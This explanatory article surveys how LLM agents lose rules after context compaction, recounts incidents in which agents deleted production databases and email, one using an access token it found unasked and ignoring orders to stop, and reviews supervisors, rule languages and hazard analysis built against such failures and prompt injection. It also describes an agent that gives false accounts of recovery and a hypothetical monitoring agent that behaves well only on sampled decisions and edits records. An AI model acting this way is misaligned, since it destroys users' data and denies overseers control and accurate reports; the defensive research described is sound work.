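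*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) found similar losses in larger commercial models. The agents had to rebuild existing programs under three rules against cheating. On average, about one rule was missing after the first summary and two after the tenth. In records of real programming sessions, summaries dropped instructions on how to work or what to leave alone about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. An agent can recover its progress by rereading its files, but a rule may exist only in the conversation. Earlier compaction had little effect on task scores for the two models with the largest context windows, so a developer who checks only the finished work could miss that rules were lost.

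The harness can reduce the problem by keeping rules separate from the summary. Chen found no increase in violations when the rule was in the system message, which the harness did not compact. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message, copy any rules into a list and add the list after the summary. This kept over 90% of the rules. In a test with two possible answers, models then chose the one that followed the rule 93 to 96% of the time, up from about 54%, close to chance.

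*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that rewriting a conversation, rather than shortening it, makes an agent lose rules. As evidence, it cites a test in which agents solved as many programming tasks when the harness replaced old tool results with placeholders as when it summarised them. But Salle and colleagues point out that both methods left the original instructions in place, so neither could have lost a rule given there.

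### A production database deleted in nine seconds

PocketOS makes booking software for car rental firms. On 24 April 2026, its founder, Jer Crane, had Cursor, a programming agent running Claude Opus 4.6, working in staging, a copy of the system used for testing. Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent encountered a credential that did not match and tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data. The agent found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to send the command, and the production database was gone nine seconds later.

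Abdelwahab, giving Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, agrees that the agent found a token on the user's machine and that nobody had asked it to delete a database. Railway's dashboard held such deletions for 48 hours, but its API carried them out immediately.

Crane published his article before he knew the data would be recovered. The backups seemed to have disappeared too, so he restored a three-month-old copy and spent a day helping customers rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. According to Abdelwahab, Railway kept disaster backups elsewhere, but the command had made the customer's backups look unavailable. Tom's Hardware reported that Railway had recovered the data by 27 April, apparently in full.

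In what Crane calls a confession, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This would explain the mistake, but like the Replit agent's "panic", it is an account written after the event in answer to an angry question.

### The failures in the loop

| | Replit | OpenClaw | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing or false observation | Possibly empty query results (the agent's word only) | The instruction to wait, according to Yue | Apparently, that the volume held live data |
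| Disturbance | None confirmed | Compaction of a full context | A credential that did not match |
| Destructive action | Deleting live records | Deleting email in bulk | Deleting a storage volume |
| Feedback that came too late | Lemkin's discovery of the loss | Yue's orders to stop | Crane's discovery of the loss |
| Result | Rollback restored the data | Extent of the final loss unclear | Railway restored the data within three days |

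Both database deletions turned out to be reversible, though both users at first had reason to think otherwise. False information about recovery can cause harm of its own. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have abandoned data that he could still restore. Crane's customers did a day of emergency work even though a recoverable copy existed.

Detecting malicious text would not have helped in any of these cases, because there was no known malicious text to find. Railway's interface treated the agent's request like any other with a valid token. CaMeL's labels would probably not have stopped the request either, if no untrusted source had supplied the volume's identifier. The same deletion command can be routine in a test system and disastrous in a live one, so a supervisor needs to know what the command will destroy and whether anyone can restore it.

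### A freeze in words and a freeze in permissions

A freeze written in the context window makes some actions less likely but cannot block them, because the model still chooses the action. Withholding the credentials needed to delete data places the control in the database, which rejects any deletion command the model issues.

When Wang and colleagues repeated the instruction immediately after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. An agent with permission only to read mail would have deleted none, whether or not the summary mentioned the rule. Chen's models never broke a rule when its full text was in their context, so written rules can work well. They are useful for matters of judgement, such as which emails look important, but are a weak safeguard for data the user must not lose.

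Yue's orders to stop were also requests that the model could fail to follow. Ending the processes worked because it did not depend on the model. A remote assistant therefore needs a stop control that acts directly on the harness and that its user can reach from a phone.

After the incident, the agent told Yue that it had saved a rule to show its plan and get approval before acting. This may make another mistake less likely, but the rule is still text that the same model has to follow. Yue would be better protected if the harness withheld the delete tool until she approved a list of messages to delete. A freeze can work the same way if software outside the model blocks every change while the freeze is in force.

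### Separate systems and narrow credentials

Before the incident, Replit applications used one database for both development and live customer data, according to a company announcement carried by PulseAugur. Replit then introduced a separate database for each. An agent confined to the development database can still damage developers' work, but it cannot delete customers' records.

Replit also gave the agent access to Replit's documentation, according to its release notes (Replit, 2025). This could prevent another false answer about rollback if the agent consults the documentation. Replit also added a planning mode in which the agent discusses a project without altering it. That restriction is enforced only if the harness disables the tools that make changes. Crane cites a case from December 2025 in which a Cursor employee acknowledged a bug in Cursor's planning mode after an agent had deleted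 files despite orders to halt.

Separation also makes testing safer, but a test is useful only if it reproduces the conditions that cause failures. Yue's small inbox never triggered compaction, so weeks of success there were weak evidence of how the agent would handle her real one. A better test would have used thousands of copied messages and continued through several compactions.

PocketOS had a separate staging system, but the agent had access to a token for the live system. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and did not know that it could delete volumes. He complains that Railway's tokens could not be restricted. Abdelwahab replies that tokens could be limited to a workspace, a project or one environment within a project, but concedes that the process for creating a token did not make this choice obvious.

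Both have a point. A token limited to staging could not have deleted the live database. But if Crane needed to manage domains in production, a token limited to production might still have been able to delete its volumes. To prevent that, he would have needed a token that allowed only domain changes, which is why he asks for limits on operations as well as on environments.

Railway now promotes a connection for agents that offers a fixed set of tools and leaves no token on disk. An agent can still misuse a permitted tool, or bypass the connection if it finds an old token elsewhere, so Abdelwahab's claim that the connection makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is too strong. The harness has to keep the agent away from other credentials on the machine, for example by running it in an isolated environment that contains only the files for its task.

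### Deletions that someone can undo

Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced on 1 May that volume deletions through the programming interface would also wait 48 hours. Abdelwahab explains that the software calculates a deletion time and marks the volume as scheduled. Until that time, the customer can cancel a deletion that would have been irreversible without the delay.

The delay covers only deletion of the whole volume. An agent that empties a table or overwrites every customer's address may leave the volume in place, so there is no scheduled deletion to cancel. Protecting against this requires keeping earlier copies of the data. The agent must also be unable to shorten the delay, or it could remove the safeguard while carrying out its task.

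Backups need the same independence. Crane quotes Railway's documentation as stating that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, so a single command could remove both the data and the customer's means of restoring it. Railway now delays deletion of the backups too. It is safer to keep at least one copy under an account whose credentials the agent cannot obtain. That copy also has to be recent. Crane's backup was three months old and lacked all later reservations. Someone also has to practise restoring the copy, so that in an emergency the user does not have to ask the agent whether recovery is possible.

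### Will people read the request?

Another safeguard is to ask a person to approve any irreversible step through a channel that the agent cannot use. Crane wants confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, and suggests typing the volume's name or approving the deletion by text message or email. But an agent can supply the name like any other argument, and it can approve the deletion by email if it can read and act on the user's mail, as Yue's could.

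The usual objection to approval requests, as with saved notes, is that people approve by habit, so a user who has accepted 200 harmless steps may not notice that the next one deletes a database. These incidents do not show how often this happens, because Lemkin, Yue and Crane never received a request to approve the deletion. The nearest evidence is Yue's remark, quoted by Windows Central, that she became overconfident after the task had worked for weeks on her test inbox. This is one person's explanation and concerns trust in an agent, not approval requests, but it shows that an expert can become less careful after a run of good results.

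The harness can ask for approval less often if it lets an agent edit test data and delete its own temporary files freely. If live deletions go through a waiting period, few irreversible steps remain, and the user can give those more attention. Railway also offers staged changes, which a user reviews together before any take effect. This replaces many approval requests with one, although the user could miss a deletion in a long list of routine edits.

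If the PocketOS agent had written its own approval request, it might have asked to delete a staging volume, and Crane might reasonably have agreed. The hosting service should write the request instead and include facts from its records, such as which application uses the volume, when the volume last received data and whether a separate backup exists.

Even a careful user will sometimes approve the wrong deletion, and a delay before the data is erased gives that user time to notice. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes, so a 48-hour delay would have been more than enough for him. An archive that nobody opens until the end of the quarter would need a longer delay, or a backup kept until someone next checks the archive.

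## A supervisor between an agent and its tools: the software release agent

A hosting company can hold a deletion for 48 hours, but some actions affect the public at once. *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI* (Gu and Zhu, 2026) uses the example of an agent that releases software. The agent plans a patch, runs tests and a security scan, asks a person for approval and then deploys the patch. Suppose someone hides an instruction in a bug report telling the agent to deploy immediately. Deploying is part of the agent's job, and it has permission to do so. The same call might be correct an hour later, but it is wrong now because the tests have not run and nobody has approved the patch.

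Gu and Zhu are concerned with actions that happen out of order or too often. For example, an agent may use one approval for two releases, or two agents may hold a lock that only one should have. To catch this, a supervisor needs a record of what has already happened. A guard classifier would only check whether the text looks malicious. Access control determines who may deploy, but a permission usually stays valid after its first use.

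### Events that a supervisor can refuse

The design is based on supervisory control theory, which Ramadge and Wonham published in 1987 for systems that change through separate events. The supervisor can refuse only controllable events, but it has to keep the system out of forbidden states whatever uncontrollable events occur. It should also leave some way to finish the task, a property called nonblocking, because refusing everything would be safe but would prevent the agent from finishing.

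The release agent's tool calls, messages and memory writes are controllable, but its test results, the reviewer's decision and any incident that makes the company freeze releases are not. This supervisor keeps the freeze in its own record, whereas the freeze at Replit existed only as an instruction to the model.

### Places, marks and transitions

Gu and Zhu keep that record in a Petri net, a diagram with rules for moving marks around it. A place represents a condition or a resource, such as "approved" or "calls remaining", and each mark in it is one unit. A transition represents an action or an event. A transition can occur only if every place that feeds into it holds enough marks. When it occurs, it removes those marks and adds marks to the places it leads to. The arrangement of all the marks, called the marking, is the supervisor's record of the current state.

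For example, after the release agent plans its patch, one mark goes to a place for the pending tests and another to a place for the pending scan. The agent can run the tests and the scan in either order, but the next step needs a mark from each. The complete net has 20 places and 18 transitions. It starts with one task, one available reviewer, one slot in the release schedule and no freeze.

A tool call runs only if it passes four checks:

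1. The harness can match the proposal to a transition that this agent may request.
2. A validator accepts the call's arguments, for example by comparing them with a list of permitted values.
3. The places that feed into the transition hold the marks it needs.
4. A safety table, computed beforehand, permits the move from the current marking.

Gu and Zhu use "supervisor" only for the component behind the fourth check, but all four checks are part of the trusted software outside the model. If the call passes, the harness runs it and updates the marks. Otherwise, the model receives an error.

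The planted order to deploy fails the third check because the place for approvals is empty. Rewording the order doesn't help an attacker, since this check depends only on the marks and the requested transition.

### An approval that works only once

A transition can use a mark in two ways. It can spend the mark, which removes it, or test for the mark and leave it in place. If deployment only tests for an approval, one approval permits any number of deployments. If deployment spends the approval, each one needs its own. With M₀ approvals at the start, the number left at any time is

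M = M₀ + (approvals given) − (executions) ≥ 0.

The number of marks cannot be negative, so executions cannot exceed approvals plus M₀. If M₀ is zero and a reviewer approves two deployments, a third attempt to deploy fails.

This rule holds for any number of approvals, and a designer can prove it from the net without examining every possible state. A finite automaton has a fixed number of states and needs a different one for each possible number of unused approvals, so the designer would have to limit that number in advance.

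The designer has to decide whether an action consumes each condition or only tests it. In the release net, starting a rollout consumes the approval and the schedule slot but only tests that no freeze is in force.

A mark can also carry data, which Gu and Zhu call its colour. For example, an approval can carry a digest, a short code computed from the contents of the approved patch. The rollout can then proceed only if the digest matches the patch being released, so nobody can use one patch's approval to deploy another.

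The same method would also work for the printing firm's invoice. An approval that included an amount and an account number would permit one payment of that amount to that account. This method would not help if the employee had approved the attacker's account number.

Budgets work the same way, with one mark for each permitted call. But an agent may use all its marks before it finishes the task, so a counting rule does not guarantee that the agent can finish.

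### Removing unsafe states backwards

The safety table is needed because a permitted action can lead to a forbidden state through events that nobody can refuse. To build it, the designer begins with all the markings the net can reach, apart from the forbidden ones. Call this set W₀. Software then repeats one step:

Wⱼ₊₁ = Wⱼ minus every marking from which an uncontrollable event leads outside Wⱼ.

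The procedure stops when a pass removes nothing. For the release agent, the forbidden outcome is a version going live during a freeze. Suppose a rollout, once started, finishes by itself and puts the new version live.

| Pass | State removed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Start | New version went live during a freeze | Forbidden |
| 1 | Rollout under way, releases frozen | The rollout may finish |
| 2 | Rollout under way, no freeze | An incident may start a freeze |
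| 3 | None | Only the agent can start a rollout, and the supervisor can refuse |

The supervisor must therefore refuse to start the rollout, even when the tests have passed, a person has approved the patch and no freeze is in force.

The software also removes markings from which the agent can never finish. Removing one may give another marking an uncontrollable route out of the set, so the software alternates the two kinds of removal until neither changes anything. The table then permits a controllable action only if it leads to a marking still in the set. No other safe, nonblocking supervisor that decides from the marking alone could permit more.

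### The rollout that no safe supervisor permits

Gu and Zhu applied this method to five versions of the release process. In the first three, they unrealistically assumed that the supervisor could prevent a rollout from finishing once it had started.

| Release process | Possible markings | Markings kept | Markings reached under supervision | Can it deploy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One phase, completion refusable | 27 | 22 | 20 | No |
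| The same, with a way to abort | 28 | 25 | 20 | No |
| The same, with an end to freezes | 30 | 28 | 28 | Yes |
| The same, but completion not refusable | 30 | 24 | 20 | No |
| Two phases, completion not refusable | 32 | 30 | 30 | Yes |

The first process cannot deploy because its freezes never end. A frozen rollout or an unused approval would leave the agent unable to finish, so the supervisor blocks all approvals. Adding a way to abort solves the problem for frozen rollouts but not for unused approvals. The process works once freezes can end.

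The fourth version is more realistic because the company's servers complete a rollout without further action by the agent. The backward removal in the previous table then applies, so no safe supervisor can permit a deployment.

Gu and Zhu restore deployment by dividing the rollout into two phases. The servers first prepare the new version without showing it to users, and a separate publish step puts it live. If an incident freezes releases during preparation, the supervisor blocks the publish step until the freeze ends. The fault in the one-phase process was in the deployment system, so a more cautious model or a better classifier could not have fixed it. Railway's delay on deletions works on a similar principle.

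The publish step has to be quick. If it took ten minutes to reach every server, an incident could happen in that time and the original problem would return.

Another unrealistic assumption in the table is that the supervisor can refuse test verdicts and the reviewer's approval. When Gu and Zhu made these events uncontrollable in the fourth process, only six markings remained, all of them final states. No supervisor for that process could therefore be both safe and nonblocking, but the two-phase process still worked.

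### The injection test

Gu and Zhu tested the checks against simulated prompt injection, using a script in place of a language model. The script usually proposed the correct next step. An injected instruction made it try to start the rollout immediately, with a probability that they varied from 0 to 50%. The script also proposed a legitimate step too early 15% of the time. They ran 10,000 episodes at each injection probability.

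They compared the supervisor with no protection and with two imaginary classifiers, which missed 10% and 30% of the injections. The classifiers reduced unauthorized deployments but did not eliminate them. Even without injections, about 15% of episodes with a classifier ended in an unauthorized deployment, because the script sometimes tried to deploy before asking for approval, and there was no malicious text to detect.

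With the supervisor, no unauthorized deployments occurred at any injection probability, and the script completed every task. Besides the injected proposals, the supervisor refused about 1.5 legitimate but early ones per episode.

The zero follows from the design of the net, since a rollout cannot start without using up an approval. The episodes confirm that the checks work as intended, but they do not measure how often planted text would hijack a real model. The classifiers' error rates were also assumptions, so the test does not measure how well any actual classifier performs.

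The script included no incidents and its reviewer always approved, so it tested the check for marks but not the safety table. Gu and Zhu show by reasoning alone that the table would block an injected order to publish during a freeze.

### Refusals and retries

In the original theory, a refused event does not happen. A language-model agent, however, receives an error and may propose the same action again, and each attempt requires another call to the model. If planted text keeps prompting the agent to request a forbidden action, the supervisor can keep the system safe while the agent uses up its budget on refused requests.

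Permitting every safe action can therefore be expensive. In an example from Gu and Zhu, an agent can go directly to its goal or first enter a room where it may ask for something forbidden. Let a be the probability that it asks to enter the room, and b the probability that, once inside, it proposes the forbidden action and not the exit. The expected number of model calls is

1 + a/(1 − b) if the supervisor permits the room, and 1/(1 − a) if it does not.

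With a = 0.5 and b = 0.99, the agent needs 51 calls on average if the supervisor lets it enter the room and 2 if the supervisor doesn't. The room is safe because the supervisor would refuse the forbidden action every time, but refusing entry saves 49 calls on average.

The designer of the release agent has a similar choice. If planted text might prompt the agent to ask for deployment after the tests but before the scan, the supervisor can require the scan before the tests, so the agent is never in that position. In the model that Gu and Zhu used, this saves calls if the probability of a premature request is above 43/60, or about 72%. At 98%, it reduces the expected number of extra refusals from 24.4 to 1.2. The designer needs to add only one place to the net.

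These savings depend on a good estimate of the agent's behaviour. If the true values in the room example were a = 0.99 and b = 0.01, a designer who relied on the earlier figures would refuse entry, and the agent would need 100 calls instead of 2. The mistake would not reduce safety, because this adjustment can only add refusals.

The calculation also assumes that a refusal does not change what the agent proposes next, although a real agent may adapt or give up. In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) found that their agent sometimes did not retry after a refusal in healthcare tasks, even though it could, and the share of permitted tasks it completed fell from 90% to 83%. In *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026) report that four in five simulated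 mission episodes with a refusal still ended in an acceptable outcome.

An error message that explains a refusal could help an agent recover. The supervisor that Xiao and colleagues built can name the missing step, such as checking the refund policy before issuing a refund. Gu and Zhu instead hide which actions the supervisor would permit, partly because their cost calculation requires it and partly because refusals can leak information. Planted text could make an agent attempt a protected action, infer a secret from the refusal and send it out through a permitted call. A message that an approval is missing reveals little, so its help to the agent is probably worth the risk.

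### What the proof leaves out

The supervisor controls the order and number of actions, but the net does not show whether their contents are harmful. A patch with a hidden back door can pass the tests, get a reviewer's approval and go live, and a permitted message can contain a password. Gu and Zhu leave these problems to the tests and human review in the workflow and to the validator, which they do not analyse. CaMeL's labels could form part of the validator, because they record where each argument came from.

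For the failures it does cover, the guarantee is a mathematical proof about the net. It applies to the real system only under four assumptions, the last of which has two parts. Gu and Zhu give examples of how each assumption can fail.

| Assumption | Example of failure |
|---|---|
| The net starts in the correct state | It begins with an approval that nobody gave |
| Each real step matches its transition | The harness treats deletion of a live database as deletion of a test database |
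| The forbidden markings cover every unsafe state | The designer left out a credential leak |
| Every consequential action passes through the supervisor | The agent calls the deployment service from a command line |
| Every relevant outside event reaches the supervisor | Nobody reports an incident that freezes releases |

Gu and Zhu think the interface that matches proposals to transitions is the part most likely to contain errors. If it confused the live database with the test one, an agent could follow every rule in the net and still delete live data.

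The net also has to stay small enough to analyse. The two-phase release process has only 32 markings, but adding details such as the identity of each patch can make the number grow exponentially. A company with many agents and shared resources might have to limit the model to its most dangerous actions.

### Complete mediation

The last two rows of the table concern complete mediation. A designer can achieve it for actions by isolating the agent and giving all its credentials to a broker, a trusted program that makes calls on the agent's behalf. An agent that opens a command line then has no credential for the deployment service. Isolation alone is a weak basis for assuming complete mediation, since agents under test reached outside systems in 2026. If an agent escapes, the broker still limits what it can do, unless the agent finds a credential elsewhere, as the PocketOS agent did.

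Outside events need a different solution, because isolating the agent does not ensure that anyone reports an incident. The harness automatically receives the result of each call it makes, and it can require reviewers to record their decisions through an authenticated form. Other events must come from the systems that detect them. If the supervisor receives an event that the net does not allow at that point, it stops permitting actions and alerts a person. It cannot react to an event it never receives or distinguish a late incident report from a prompt one. Gu and Zhu therefore suggest that it check the incident system for an active freeze before permitting a release.

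The supervisor must also handle requests one at a time. Otherwise, two agents could both pass the check for the last remaining approval before either had used it.

The supervisor may wrongly permit some actions even if every action passes through it. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) describes a control layer for robots and claims to prove that it mediates every action. But in 1,000 simulated trials, the layer intercepted only 96.2% of unauthorized actions.

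Their layer also monitors actions after they start, because conditions around a robot can change while it is moving. With this monitoring, the robot continued after conditions had become unsafe in 22.2% of cases, down from 100%. Interrupting a movement, like the publish step, gives the supervisor another chance to refuse. But a robot may already have hit something before it is interrupted, while an unpublished version has not reached any user.

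### Writing rules about sequences of calls

A designer can also control the order of actions without modelling a whole workflow. *AgentSpec* (2025) presents a language in which each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, if an agent attempts a payment and the amount exceeds a limit, the harness asks the user to confirm the payment.

Checks of individual calls can miss violations that develop over several steps. In an example from Kekatos and colleagues, an agent planning a medical evacuation requests protective medical markings for an aircraft, plans a route across the front line, adds ammunition to the cargo description and then orders the crossing. Each call looks acceptable on its own, but together they put ammunition on an aircraft that must carry only medical cargo. Their system tries each call on a copy of a simulated world before letting it take effect. They report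 that the system's assurance fails if the list of tools is incomplete or someone can forge the evidence.

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Agent-C, whose rules refer directly to earlier and later tool calls. "Before" requires one call to precede another, "After" requires one to follow another, and "Seq" requires calls to occur in a particular sequence. Rules can also refer to stored data. For example, a shop can require its agent to verify a customer's identity before opening an order, and to check that the order belongs to that customer.

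Before each tool call, a program called a solver checks whether the conversation can continue in a way that satisfies all the rules. If it can't, Agent-C rejects the call and makes the model generate another. Agent-C can discard just the faulty part of a call when the model is open, but it has to request a complete new call from a commercial model.

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on 115 retail and 50 airline tasks, with another language model playing the customer. They added 17 tasks in each setting in which the customer tried to get the agent to break the rules. The first pair of result columns shows the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed without breaking a rule. The second pair shows how often the hostile customer succeeded.

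| Setting and model | Completed, model alone | Completed, Agent-C | Harm, model alone | Harm, Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.5% | 80.5% | 29.4% | 0% |
| Retail, GPT-5 | 71.0% | 73.6% | 3.9% | 0% |
| Airline, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.0% | 43.5% | 11.8% | 0% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 38.0% | 42.8% | 2.0% | 0% |

The agents also followed the rules in every task with Agent-C, as expected, because the software refuses any call that breaks a rule as written. The completion rates are more informative because they suggest that the refusals did not prevent useful work, although part of the gain comes from the scoring, which gives no credit for a task completed by breaking a rule. The hostile tests were small, and Claude's 29.4% is 5 of 17 tasks.

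Kamath and colleagues compared Agent-C with *AgentSpec* only on the open Qwen3 models. With Qwen3-32B, the agent completed 53% of ordinary retail tasks under Agent-C, 37% under AgentSpec and 26% with neither. In the airline tasks, AgentSpec did slightly better, at 39% to Agent-C's 36%. The Agent-C team wrote the rules for both systems, so specialists in AgentSpec might have got better results with it. Agent-C also increased the average time per ordinary task with this model from 333 to 480 seconds.

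### Contracts with assumptions and guarantees

In ContrAgent, Xiao and colleagues express rules as contracts. Each contract contains an assumption about the agent's surroundings and a guarantee about the agent's behaviour. For example, the assumption might be that a policy service supplies a valid refund limit, and the guarantee might be that the agent never exceeds it. When something goes wrong, the record shows whether the agent broke its guarantee or the policy service failed.

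ContrAgent translates each contract into an automaton and updates it after each action, so it can check a call without using another model. In live tests, it controlled Gemini 2.5 Flash on 280 customer-service tasks from SOPBench, a benchmark with explicit rules for banks, hotels, hospitals and similar services.

| Protection | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Extra time per task |
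|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% | – |
| Rules in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 s |
| Second model judging every call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.1 s |

Putting the rules in the prompt made the agent refuse many permitted requests. It completed only 18% of permitted tasks with ten or more constraints, compared with at least 77% for ContrAgent at every level of complexity. With a smaller Gemini model, the prompt blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98%.

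These results show that a program can enforce clear rules more reliably than a prompt in this setting. SOPBench supplied the rules in a form that Xiao and colleagues could translate directly into contracts. Few companies have such a complete set of rules, and the program can't enforce a rule that is missing. Two of the three researchers belong to Sponsio Labs, whose software was the starting point for ContrAgent.

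Their results for prompt injection are weaker evidence, because the researchers replayed recorded runs from AgentDojo instead of running live agents, and a replay cannot show what an agent would have tried after a refusal. They also used the benchmark's reference answers to decide which recipients and other targets were legitimate. Across 22 models, ContrAgent would have reduced the attack success rate from 18.0% to 5.3%. Of the attacks it missed, 82% involved no malicious tool call, and the others used arguments that were legitimate in themselves.

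### Rules or a model of the workflow?

Rules are easier to write than a complete Petri net. Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 translate a written retail policy into Agent-C rules, and an agent running Qwen3-8B scored the same with these rules as with human-written ones. Xiao and colleagues also use a model to draft contracts, then translate each one back into ordinary language for a person to review.

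But a "Before" rule that requires approval before deployment remains satisfied after the first deployment, so one approval could permit several deployments. The designer would have to add a check that no earlier deployment had used the approval. The Petri net needs no added check because deployment uses up the mark.

The larger difference concerns events that the supervisor cannot refuse. Agent-C permits a call if some future sequence of events would satisfy the rules, and it assumes that no other process changes the data its tools use. ContrAgent blocks a call when that call makes a violation certain. Under a rule against publishing during a freeze, both systems would therefore allow a one-phase rollout to start, because an incident might not occur. If one did occur, the supervisor would have no call left to refuse, and the rollout would finish.

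A designer who already knew about this danger could write a rule against starting such a rollout. Gu and Zhu's method finds the danger from a model of the release process, provided that someone has included the incident in the model and correctly marked the rollout's completion as uncontrollable. This modelling is easiest to justify for actions that can become harmful after they start. A rule that an agent must verify a customer's identity before opening an order needs much less modelling, because the supervisor can refuse the call when it would break the rule.

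## Choosing controls from a system's structure: hazard analysis and the NIST overlays

A supervisor can enforce only the rules somebody has thought of. PocketOS had no rule against deleting storage volumes with a token meant for web domains, because its founder did not know the token could do this. A supervisor computed from a formal model has the same limit, because a designer must first specify which states are forbidden.

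System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from safety engineering, starts with the harm a particular system could do and works back to the controls it needs. The US standards institute NIST instead plans ready-made sets of controls for broad types of AI system, and an organisation would adapt the set for the type it uses.

### From a loss to a constraint

Engineers have used STPA mainly in fields such as aviation. Many older methods focus on components that could break, but an accident can also happen when every component works as designed. In the one-phase software rollout, for example, a new version could go live during a freeze even though nothing had malfunctioned.

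Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, describe the method in four steps:

1. The analysts list the people whom the system affects and what each of them values. Losing something a person values, such as privacy, is a loss. A hazard is a state of the system that could lead to a loss, and a constraint is the condition that prevents the hazard.
2. They draw the control structure, which shows who or what controls each process, by which actions, and what feedback returns. A controller can be a program, an employee or a regulator.
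3. For every control action in the drawing, they ask when it would be unsafe.
4. They ask why each unsafe action might happen, then add or change controls and repeat the analysis.

For step 3, *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) gives four ways an action can be unsafe. The examples here apply them to a freeze on software releases.

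| How the action is unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Missing when needed | An incident occurs and nobody starts a freeze |
| Present when it does harm | A freeze blocks the patch that would end the incident |
| At the wrong time | The freeze starts after the new version has gone live |
| For too long or too short a time | The freeze ends before anyone has repaired the fault |

Each answer leads to a constraint. The analysts might conclude from the second row that a named manager must be able to release an emergency patch during a freeze. A designer who started with the rule "nothing goes live during a freeze" could easily miss the need for this exception.

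Barrett and colleagues expect errors of timing and duration to be particularly hard to prevent when people supervise an AI, because the AI may act much faster than its supervisors can, as the PocketOS agent did.

### A calendar agent, from hazard to rule

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to an agent that resolves calendar clashes, with tools to list events, change an event and send an email. In the paper's example, a user's noon appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease clashes with a work meeting. The agent offers to move the meeting to 3 pm, and the user agrees. The agent then emails the user's colleagues about the change and reveals details of the medical appointment.

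This example involves no attacker. A guard classifier might catch the email, but only if it detected from the appointment's title that the information was sensitive. It might also block harmless messages.

Doshi and colleagues instead derive two rules, one from the user's interest in privacy and one from the colleagues' interest in hearing about changes.

| Step | Privacy | Timely notice |
|---|---|---|
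| Person affected | The user | The other people at the meeting |
| Loss | Private information leaks | They learn of the change too late |
| Requirement | Emails give only essential details of the event, unless the user authorises more | The agent promptly tells the other attendees about any change |
| Enforceable rule | An email must leave out any data that its recipient may not see | One email to each attendee must directly follow every change |

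Software outside the model can enforce only the last row, because it can check a label on a piece of data and the order of two tool calls but can't reliably judge whether a detail is "essential" or an email is "prompt". Under the privacy rule, an event's details are private from anyone not attending, and anything the agent derives from them is at least as private. CaMeL's labels work similarly. The rule about notices concerns the order of calls, like the rules in Agent-C.

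A developer can then sort the agent's possible actions into four groups, so that the agent asks the user only when the answer could prevent a real loss. Some actions are always blocked, such as sending private data by email. Others are required, such as sending the notice after a change. The agent may take low-risk actions without asking, including sending the first notice to each attendee, but it must get the user's confirmation before it puts private information in an email.

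The two rules can conflict. Doshi and colleagues suggest that a cautious developer could block all email once the agent has listed the calendar's events. But an agent that has to list events to find a clash could not then send the compulsory notice. Their more flexible option avoids this conflict by hiding unrelated events from the model before it writes the email.

Required actions are also harder to enforce than prohibitions. A supervisor that can only refuse calls cannot make the model write to anyone. It could refuse every other call until the notice has gone out, but the agent might then stop without sending it. A developer could avoid the problem by combining the change and the notice in a single tool, so that neither happens without the other.

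The privacy rule needs a label on every piece of data. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard in which such labels are minimal and optional. Doshi and colleagues propose compulsory labels that state what each tool can do, how confidential its data is and whether its output is trustworthy. If a tool marked some data as possibly personal, the supervisor could ask the user. This works only if the labels are correct, which a company can check more easily for its own tools than for third-party tools.

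Doshi and colleagues tested these rules only in a formal model. They described the agent's steps, tools and messages in Alloy, a language for such models, and a program then searched every sequence of steps up to a fixed length. It quickly found sequences that leaked private data when the rules were absent, but found none when they were applied. The agent could still reschedule an event and email the participants under the rules. This is good evidence that the rules work together in the model, but the test did not include a language model. The researchers planned to build software that would intercept real tool calls and to measure how often it would interrupt users, but had not yet done either.

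### Failures around a monitoring system

STPA also covers the people who supervise a system and the channels that connect them to it. Barrett and colleagues imagine a national intelligence agency whose AI agents read chat messages and flag possible bomb threats. Staff choose the terms the agents look for and review samples of the agents' decisions.

In control engineering terms, the staff are the controller. The actuator carries their instructions to the agents, and the sensor reports what the agents are doing. Any of the three can fail while the other two work.

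| Part | Failure | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | Staff miscalculate the error rate from the samples | They make a harmful change or leave a bad setting in place |
| Actuator | A correct update waits for testing or approval | Suspects adopt new ways of writing in the meantime |
| Sensor | An agent predicts which decisions staff will sample and follows instructions only for those | Staff believe that the agent works better than it does |

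All three failures can end in a missed bomb threat, but they need different remedies. Better statistical training might help staff calculate the error rate, but it would not speed up an update.

The sensor failure is the hardest for staff to notice. Suppose they review 5% of conversations. If an agent flags every threat in that sample but only half of the threats elsewhere, staff see no missed threats, while the true miss rate is 47.5%. Reviewing 10% would reduce the true rate only to 45%, and staff would still see no missed threats. A better control would be to choose the sample at random after the agent has made its decisions, and to draw it from a record the agent cannot edit. The second precaution matters because Barrett and colleagues also describe an agent that alters a conversation so that its decision looks correct.

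An instruction can do harm even if it arrives on time and the agent obeys it. In another of their scenarios, an agent has found patterns that predict threats better than the terms the staff chose. Staff notice that it is ignoring some of those terms and order it to use them, which makes it more likely to miss a threat. They had measured whether the agent followed their instructions, but they needed to measure how many threats it caught.

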